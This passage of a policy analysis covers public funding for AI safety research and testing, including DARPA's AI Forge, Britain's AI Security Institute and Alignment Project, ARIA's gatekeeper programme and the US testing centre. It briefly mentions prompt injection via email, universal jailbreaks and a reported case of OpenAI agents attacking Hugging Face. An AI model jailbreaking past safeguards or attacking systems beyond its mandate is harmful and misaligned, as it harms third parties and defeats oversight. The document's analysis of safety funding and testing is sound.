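This is too broad as a description of the three fields. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ interpretability researchers and have published methods and software. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to work on robustness. If a stranger can take over an office assistant by hiding instructions in an email, businesses will not let the assistant read their email. Companies have a strong commercial reason to work on control too, because a customer who buys an agent to manage its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions.

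The claim is more convincing for some of the individual challenges. A hospital or an army that rents a model cannot inspect it after a failure the way its developer can. Tools for tracing a failure from the outside would help the customer work out who was to blame, and the developer may not be eager to pay for that. The claim is also more convincing for common measures of robustness, because each company would rather choose the test on which its own product does well. Only governments need agents that can work with files at several levels of secrecy without mixing them up.

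Even in fields where companies are active, they may do less research than the Samuelson condition requires. DARPA claims only that the problems are not industry's "primary focus". This is easier to defend than a claim that industry neglects them entirely, but harder to test, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each line of research.

The companies that helped choose AI Forge's challenges know better than any official which problems they are not working on. But they had a reason to name problems they would like someone else to solve, and DARPA tells them that AI Forge will let them draw on the best university researchers. If they did, AI Forge could crowd out some of their own projects. DARPA could reduce this risk by asking each company, in confidence, what it already spends on a problem before adding it to the list.

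### Twelve months at a time

The Pentagon also funds university science through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. Each team receives an average of about $7.5M over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. That is about $1.5M a year, the same rate as AI Forge's first-round cap, but for five times as long. Only 20 of 451 initial applications won awards in 2026.

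One year is shorter than a single phase of the helicopter programme. It is also too short for a new doctoral student to finish a degree, so a university will mostly assign people it already has, perhaps taking them off other safety projects. The choice is narrower still because only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the Pitch Phase to take part.

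Short projects have some advantages in a field that changes this quickly. DARPA can stop paying for an idea that has failed, and a university that loses one round can apply again about six months later. A year may be plenty for building a robustness test or adapting an existing method to a new model, but it is a poor fit for the more ambitious aims, such as estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Unlike the biologists with five-year funding, a team that must impress a council within 12 months has reason to choose something it already knows how to do.

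Nobody has said who will maintain the software afterwards. Kitware and IBM maintained earlier tools partly because the tools were useful to their own businesses. A professor whose contract has ended may have no staff or reason to update a test each time a new model appears. A small maintenance budget, awarded after the demonstration to the tools people use, would cost much less than rebuilding them.

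### Military needs and everyone else's

Supporters of AI Forge who shared its launch letter on the web forum LessWrong see the military connection as an advantage. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, they call the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. Military officers have good reason to insist on weapons that do what their operators intend, and civilians can benefit when the military pays for reliability first, as happened with early integrated circuits. AI Forge's research is also unclassified, so outsiders should be able to use the results.

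But military users do not need everything that the public needs. The challenges concern systems that government personnel will operate, often against an enemy, and DARPA repeatedly asks for safeguards that do not reduce mission performance. A civilian regulator might accept a slower system to reduce accidents. None of the first 15 challenges is about fraud, intimate images made without consent, or other harms to people who never chose to use AI.

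The Orange Book bundled assurance with military features. AI Forge's researchers could avoid this by keeping the general method separate from the military application, so that a tool for tracing an agent's mistakes works as well in a hospital as on a drone.

### Could the research speed up AI?

The programme's official hypothesis is that its research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Safer systems and wider use can go together, but they affect total harm in opposite directions:

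expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × damage per failure

Suppose agencies use an AI agent a million times a year, it fails once in 10,000 uses, and each failure costs $50,000. The expected harm is $5M a year. If research halves the failure rate and agencies respond by using the agent three times as often, the expected harm rises to $7.5M. Agencies would also get three times as much useful work, so the change might still be worthwhile despite the added harm.

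Some of the challenges would also make AI systems more capable. One of the original 15 aims to improve systems that can plan and carry out scientific research on computers, and to check their results. Another concerns systems that keep learning after release. DARPA holds that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and wants researchers to make them secure. If they succeed, companies that had held back because of the security problems would have less reason to. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior official at NSF, welcomed AI Forge because it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

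Interpretability is harder to classify. A method that reveals why a model makes mistakes can help an inspector reject the model, or help its developer train a stronger one. A shared measure of robustness seems less likely to speed up AI progress in general, since its main use is to show where a system fails. The Governing Council could favour projects that develop such measures when two proposals are otherwise equal. It would have to do so before making the award, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

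## The UK AI Security Institute and its international research fund

AI Forge pays outside researchers for a year at a time. Britain has spent more on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public institute that employs its own researchers and tests AI models before companies release them. By 2026 AISI had recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had set up the Alignment Project, a £27M international research fund. In 2026 AISI's chief scientist and other members of the team that ran the fund left to start a non-profit based largely in California.

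### From taskforce to security institute

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100M. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" and explained why in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the staff were studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or undermine human control, and that it was not their job to judge free speech or decide what counts as bias. Kyle described this as work already under way, so the new name probably changed the institute's image more than its research. It did confirm that research on other harms to third parties, such as those from biased hiring software, would need public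 money from somewhere else.

Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's government funding in 2025 at £240M and its annual budget at about £66M, several times what its American counterpart gets. Both figures can be right if the £240M is meant to cover three to four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120M, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would pay for almost two more years at £66M a year.

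By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. IT之家's *英国将加强网络防御，AI 国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度*, a Chinese news report, cites the UK Parliament for this figure and for the claim that the tests led companies to make changes before release. It also summarises the institute's first report on AI trends, which found that AI models could complete fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025. The institute's testers also went from needing minutes to needing hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request.

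Companies test their own models and often publish the results, but no company can inspect its rivals' unreleased models. Comparisons of unreleased models from different companies therefore probably would not exist without public money.

The institute has no legal existence separate from its government department, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but a future prime minister could move or shrink it just as quickly. In October the AI minister promised stronger protection against AI risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*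 that his plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

### Why researchers took government jobs

AISI's job advertisements have offered researchers up to about £145,000 a year, combining a civil service salary with an allowance for technical skills. That is a lot for a British civil servant, but a leading AI company can pay several times as much. A researcher offered £400,000 by a company would have to value other aspects of the AISI job enough to accept about £255,000 a year less. There may be enough researchers willing to do that to fill 100 posts, but probably not 1,000.

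Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and under-resourced. The institute could also offer researchers plenty of computing power and early access to the best models, which a university could not. Its recruiters say it operates like a start-up inside the government.

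Some of these attractions may not last. Irving and several colleagues left in 2026 to found Resolution, which aims to raise an initial $100M to $150M and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They plan to combine mathematical theory with large-scale automated research, and expect donors to find one big organisation easier to fund than many small ones. They chose not to join an AI company because they "might need to yell" if they find alignment is harder than people hope. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also gave up her full-time post at the end of September, though the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she will stay on as vice-chair.

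The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He may be right, but the departures of Leung and Irving's group are poor evidence for his claim, because Leung left for personal reasons and Irving's group for scientific ones.

Irving's move may not be a loss for the world as a whole. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, and if it raises private money, more people may end up working on alignment than before. But Britain has lost people whom officials could ask for advice, much as Australia lost part of its seL4 team. Resolution's founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

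### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. In a letter that month, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said Anthropic had let only American organisations use its new model, Mythos 5.1.

The British government lobbied American officials and the companies. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards and announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called the testing a reversal of the White House's ban, while Narayan spoke of having "retained"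 access.

A larger budget would not have prevented this problem. Companies let the institute test their models because they get skilled testing for free and want good relations with a government that buys AI. Pressure from an American president can outweigh both reasons. If access stopped for good, the institute would also find it harder to recruit, since early access to models is one of the few things it can offer staff that rich companies cannot easily beat with higher pay.

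### Inspect, the institute's test software

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it had built to run its own tests, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. A user supplies a set of test cases, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the results. The procedure can simply ask a question or let the model use tools over many steps. Inspect sends each case to the chosen model, runs any commands the model issues inside a sealed-off computer environment, and scores the outcome.

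Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI agent could break into its computers. It hides a secret code on each of 100 practice machines, and the scoring rule checks whether the agent found each code. Inspect records every message, command and reply, so a second researcher can see whether the agent broke in or found the code in a file someone had left exposed by mistake.

Inspect can also report the uncertainty in the score. If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent tests, then

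standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 tests and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is five percentage points. If a second model scores 55%, the bank can't conclude that it is better at hacking.

OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI had released free software for testing language models before Inspect, so such tools existed without the institute. Public money may have added a common tool from an organisation with no model to sell. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had written its own test software and later switched to Inspect. Every group that switches saves some engineering time and can exchange tests and records with the others, much as security teams benefit from using the same CVE numbers.

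Meridian Labs develops Inspect together with the institute. The institute also started a separate public collection of ready-made tests with the British charity Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and outside programmers add to it. Most of DARPA's earlier AI programmes left less behind. If the British government withdrew its support, the licence would let others continue developing Inspect, but someone would still have to pay engineers to update the software whenever AI companies changed how their models work. Because Inspect is widely used, a mistake in it could distort many organisations' results at once.

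### The Alignment Project

The institute launched its international fund in July 2025 with just over £15M. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences among the first backers. The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder and Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12M on technical alignment work in the previous year.

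The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote that about 100 of them were very promising and that the fund was £13M to £17M short of what it needed. By February 2026 it had raised its total to £27M, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That paid for 60 projects in eight countries, averaging about £450,000 each. Presumably, about 40 promising applications went unfunded for lack of money.

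OpenAI gave £5.6M of the £27M total, and Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5M of computing credits at the launch. Microsoft, the Australian government and several charities also contributed. The announcements do not break down the rest of the money by funder, so outsiders can't work out how much came from taxpayers.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1M. Researchers could also get computing credits and regular advice from one of the institute's alignment specialists, and private investors offered to back commercial ideas. The research subjects include economics, cryptography and cognitive science. A cryptographer, for example, might study how a weak but honest checker can detect when a much more capable system is lying.

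In February the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By August the AI Security Institute had told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The departure of Irving's team may partly explain the change, since the fund relied on their time as well as on money. Any researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application could not recover that effort.

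The first grants are too recent to have produced many results. The institute's earlier Systemic Safety Grants give a better idea of the range of work it will fund. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 winners from more than 300 applications, each receiving up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4M. A project at the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate accidents involving AI and learn from them. Imperial College London is working on ways to run AI models while keeping the data people send them confidential. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in hazardous industries.

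The accident project has a strong case for public money because a company that investigates its own failure bears the embarrassment, while its competitors also benefit from the lessons. The case for the Imperial project is weaker, since banks and hospitals would pay for confidential AI and cloud companies already sell versions of it. The institute planned for both projects to deliver useful findings within a year, but a study of how to investigate accidents will matter only if regulators or companies use it.

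For a third scheme, the Challenge Fund, the institute asks applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This is the right condition, but it is hard to enforce because any applicant can claim to meet it. Officials could ask applicants which other funders have turned the project down. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This protects the taxpayer but suits a rich university better than a small charity.

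### Money from the companies under study

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped pay for research that might show that their products are unsafe. A company could use its money to steer researchers towards problems it finds convenient, or the institute might become reluctant to upset a donor it hopes will give again.

OpenAI promised not to influence which projects the fund chose, and BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the company's contribution. The timing of the gift also supports the fund's independence, because OpenAI presented it as paying for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted. The fund's advisory board is less reassuring because, although most of its seven members are academics, one works at Google DeepMind and another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's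 board. Publishing each funder's contribution and each board member's conflicts of interest would make the arrangement easier to trust.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, made a different complaint in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), about British dependence on foreign technology companies in general. Boost has a commercial interest, since Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, but the dependence is real. For example, the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100M of public money and up to £200M of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost the provider less than their face value, and a laboratory that builds its work around one company's models will find it expensive to switch.

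People also move between the two sides. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project, took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. Officials had approved this on condition that he stayed out of any ARIA business that might involve a conflict of interest. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation five days later, after members of Parliament objected. Nobody accused him of impropriety, but officials had judged the safeguards adequate, and they might judge the fund's safeguards just as generously.

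### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA gave its own programme, Safeguarded AI, £59M, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the actions of other AI systems and offers a numerical guarantee of safety, as ARIA (2025) told applicants. For a power grid, it might work like this:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves.
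2. They specify what must not happen, such as an overloaded line.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller will keep to the specification if the model is right.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof before anyone switches the controller on.

The guarantee depends on the model of the grid, as seL4's proofs depend on assumptions about hardware. If the proof limits the chance of an overload to ε, and the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters is δ, then

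chance of an overload ≤ ε + δ

A proof with ε at one in a million is impressive, but if δ is 1%, the real guarantee is only about 1%.

ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18M to develop the machine learning for step 3, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then cancelled this whole part of the programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought these models would soon be able to do much of the work without a specialised team, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every proposal.

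This was a sensible use of the additionality test, and few public funders apply it to their own plans so openly. The teams lost the most, having spent months preparing for a competition that no one won. If ARIA does this often, good applicants will stop entering its competitions.

The programme now focuses on general tools for mathematical proof, with cybersecurity as the first large use. Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic controllers. He cited the success of DARPA's helicopter programme, whose leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and by September 2026 ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals.

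ARIA intends to release the tools for free and expects AI companies to train models on them. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more useful. But the public will also be paying for training material that makes commercial AI more capable. That may be worthwhile for proofs about firewalls, where defenders gain most directly, but ARIA can't limit the new skills to that use.

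### Why states wait for each other to pay

A safety method that one country pays for can protect people everywhere. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that countries may therefore invest too little and rely on others, as companies do. Suppose some research costs C and brings worldwide benefits of B, of which a country receives the share s. The country gains from paying for the research alone only if

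s × B > C

Britain produces roughly 3% of the world's output. If it gets the same share of the benefits, it gains from paying for research alone only when each £1 spent brings more than £33 of benefit worldwide. The world as a whole gains from anything above £1. Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 7% of the world's output. If they split the cost in proportion to their output, all three gain once £1 of research brings more than about £14.

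A joint fund makes sharing easier, but governments are still tempted to let others pay. Canada, with about 2% of world output, would still be better off if Britain and Australia covered its part. It would have more reason to contribute if each £1 it gave persuaded the others to add £6, because it would then gain once £1 of research produced about £7 of benefit worldwide. This works only if the others would withhold their £6 if Canada didn't contribute, and governments that believe in a project may not be willing to do so.

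One rich country may also gain enough from safety research to fund it alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it received a similar share of the benefits, it would gain from paying alone once £1 of research produced more than about £4 of benefits worldwide. Blomquist and colleagues call states in this position a privileged group, but they add that powerful countries acting separately could provoke each other into racing. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which gives a government a reason to keep the results secret.

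Britain spends more on AI safety work that benefits itself than on research it shares with other countries. It spends about £66M a year on the institute. British officials learn from the institute's tests of unreleased models about threats to their own banks and hospitals before other countries do, and its expertise gives Britain a say in setting standards. The Alignment Project, whose results anyone can use, raised a one-time total of £27M from more than a dozen funders.

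### Public funding elsewhere

Canada set up its AI safety institute in 2024 with a budget of C$50M over five years. That is about £5M a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget, although Canada's economy is more than half the size of Britain's. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project lets its officials learn from a much larger team than they could afford to hire.

The European Union has legal powers that the UK institute lacks. Its AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This lets the EU make companies pay for some of the testing that Britain pays for itself, though the EU still needs its own experts to tell whether a company has tested properly. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9M for outside experts to help it evaluate such models.

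Japan's and China's spending on AI safety is harder to compare. Japan's AI safety institute, which opened in 2024, is part of a larger public agency for information technology and draws on staff from several ministries and research bodies. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and institutes, which also get research money from general science budgets. Both countries therefore spend more on AI safety than their dedicated safety budgets show, but far less than the member institutions spend on AI overall.

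## The US AI testing centre and public research computing

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before companies release them. It has had three names in three years, and Congress has given it about $10M a year throughout. Most of its work continued through the name changes and a change of president, but by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

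### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute had no power to make companies cooperate, but it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute.

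The institute's staff expected changes when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, the administration instead chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed body "pro-innovation, pro-science". MeriTalk quotes Lutnick as complaining that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", although he also promised that CAISI would keep AI secure. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation".

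The centre's latest name probably comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The Space.com article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* notes that the order keeps the government's old definition of AI, so a system needs no new abilities to qualify for the new term. On 30 September NIST edited its main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

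| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Mission | AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models | Security tests, voluntary standards, assessments of foreign models | Nearly the same as CAISI's |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly from February 2024 | Two directors left within months in 2026, followed by an acting director | The same acting director |
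| Staff | Recruited under the first $10M budget | Some left | Three senior officials due to move to the White House |
| Agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI for model tests, Scale AI for research | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for model tests | First test from the Scale AI agreement |

### What continued

The centre's list of tasks has hardly changed since June 2025, when SSTI and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduced parts of it. The current version, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers generally to NIST staff instead of naming NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

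Lutnick made a more important change in 2025, when he told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The last task could conflict with the others, because if the centre found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign government could use its report to argue for the sort of rule the centre has to oppose.

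Under its new mission, the centre expanded its agreements with developers, adding Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 after renegotiating earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards weakened or removed. The centre could then test what an attacker could get from a model after defeating its refusals, instead of mostly testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

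The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with experts from other agencies taking part. Of all the centre's work, these tests have the strongest claim to additionality, because a private auditor can hire good hackers but cannot easily compare a model's answers with classified government knowledge about weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions other projects that private groups could more plausibly have started themselves, such as standards for AI agents and work with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

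The centre's research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, continued through both of the centre's changes of name. The two sides announced it in February 2025, and in October 2026 Scale published the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem. It has 600 questions on subjects such as how to synthesise a molecule, where the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models with it. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

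The government chose chemistry as the subject, so Scale might not have built this test on its own. But Scale's business is making tests, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily produce more for any subject the government cares about. The questions have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, which would make the scores much less informative. The public good is the published scores, which anyone can use without making the test less useful.

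NIST's consortium of outside organisations is harder to assess because NIST has not made its meetings or achievements public. The consortium began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In 2026 it dropped "safety" from its name and called for new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on the biases and limitations of generative tools. The renamed consortium therefore still covers at least one subject outside national security.

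### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director while the government looked for a permanent one.

Control of the centre was also moving away from the Commerce Department. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under them, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination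 with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that critics feared the White House would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. An official with direct access to the president's science office has a better chance of getting a dangerous model delayed, but nobody outside will know if that office ignores the warning.

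By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Its website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on how a model helped design a chemical weapon could help someone else try it. But a hospital choosing between two models cannot use a report that only officials and the developer can read. The centre could publish scores and withhold the dangerous details, much as Scale did with DualChem.

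Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what government testers are for if companies also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can restrict a private evaluator's access or stop hiring it. The government's agreements are voluntary too, but refusing a federal agency is harder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic after a dispute with the Pentagon. A developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary its cooperation is. The pressure to cooperate helps the centre get models to test, but it also gives developers a reason to fear that the results will be used in unrelated disputes.

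### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress provided $10M to set up the institute in fiscal year 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It gave the same amount in each of the next two years. Some accounts put the budget at about $15M because they add a loan. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that the centre received $10M from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, and spread it over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Splitting the loan equally between the two years gives:

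| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10M | None | $10M |
| 2025 | $10M | About $5M | About $15M |
| 2026 | Up to $10M | About $5M | About $15M |

The loan makes the centre's funding less stable than it appears from the total. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, and the centre's budget will fall by a third, even if its appropriation stays the same, unless Congress or another fund fills the gap. According to the Associated Press, the $10M is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

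IFP estimated the staff, computing and programme costs of the centre's assigned tasks. It put the minimum at $26M a year, for a limited centre that ran basic evaluations, wrote baseline standards and informed policymakers. Even with the loan, the centre had less than 60% of that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) notes that NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10% in the same year that the centre received its first $10M. The centre depends on NIST for standards work, so cuts to the rest of the agency can offset some of the benefit of the new money.

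### A bill that permits spending

H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20M a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It still needs votes in the full House and the Senate.

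Obernolte himself called $20M insufficient. He proposed $100M a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Committee chairman Brian Babin also wanted a higher figure but did not want an argument about money to endanger the bill. A month later Obernolte repeated his estimate of about $100M at a hearing, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kratsios agreed the centre needed more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

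The bill would authorise $20M a year for six years, or $120M in total, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. An authorisation permits Congress to fund a programme up to some amount, and an appropriation, usually passed each year, provides the money. If Congress went on appropriating $10M a year, the centre would receive half the authorised total, and a future Congress could appropriate nothing without repealing the law.

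The centre is a very small part of the federal budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST and $8.8 billion for NSF, and gives no separate figure for the centre. Ten million dollars would be less than 1% of NIST's share. Because the centre is so small, more money is easy to find if someone senior asks for it, but few members of Congress would notice a cut.

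A permanent law would still help by making it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or rewrite its tasks, which might reassure a researcher deciding whether to leave a university. MeriTalk quotes Obernolte as saying it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency, what further powers it needs and how much money.

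On the same day, the committee approved bills that would give NIST at least five more duties, including measuring data centres' energy and water use and tracking flaws in AI systems. Tracking AI flaws resembles the work of maintaining NIST's vulnerability database, which the agency was already struggling to keep up to date. Without new money, the added duties would leave NIST with less time for its existing ones.

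Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Representative Lori Trahan that would address the centre's legal status, set safety rules for frontier models and ban many state AI laws. This combination might win the support of companies that want a single national rule, but it would also tie a small testing centre, which nobody on the committee opposed, to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

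### What flat funding does to testers

If a specialist costs the centre $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10M pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. If the going rate for specialists rises by 10% a year, the same budget pays for only 33 after two years. The centre can still afford all 40 if it pays them less than they could earn elsewhere, but it will then probably lose those with the best offers.

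Kratsios told the House committee that companies easily outbid the government for experts in testing AI. He wants people to come for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service before they return to industry. This would bring in recent experience, but short stays waste more time on training. If a new tester needs t years to become fully useful and stays for T years, then

useful share of the time the government pays for = 1 − t/T

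If training takes six months, someone who stays two years is fully useful for 75% of that time, and someone who stays five years for 90%. People on short tours also know they will soon need a job at one of the companies they are testing. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

The tests are getting more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers could once just check whether the booking was correct, but now they have to go through all the agent's steps, because it may have made a serious mistake on the way. A team that has to revise its plans whenever the centre's mission changes has less time for this work. Building a good test takes months, and in 2026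 the centre had three leaders in less than a year.

### Did the security mission save the centre?

One argument for the 2025 change is that an administration that disliked the word "safety" could still support tests for cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and that testing Chinese models gave it a reason to want a capable centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security belonged together. The centre's funding stayed level, more developers signed agreements, and in 2026 both parties on the House committee voted to make the centre permanent.

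A draft announcement described by Axios showed that, days before the final decision, the administration was considering a name that still contained "safety", with nearly the same responsibilities for the centre. The word may therefore not have been unacceptable to the administration. Obernolte thinks the centre has had many of the same functions throughout, which suggests that officials may have wanted a testing centre anyway and changed the name to suit the new president.

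Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that treating AI safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The testing centre's task list supports the second claim, since it includes backdoors and biological weapons but not biased hiring software or intimate images made without consent. The consortium's group on bias is a partial exception.

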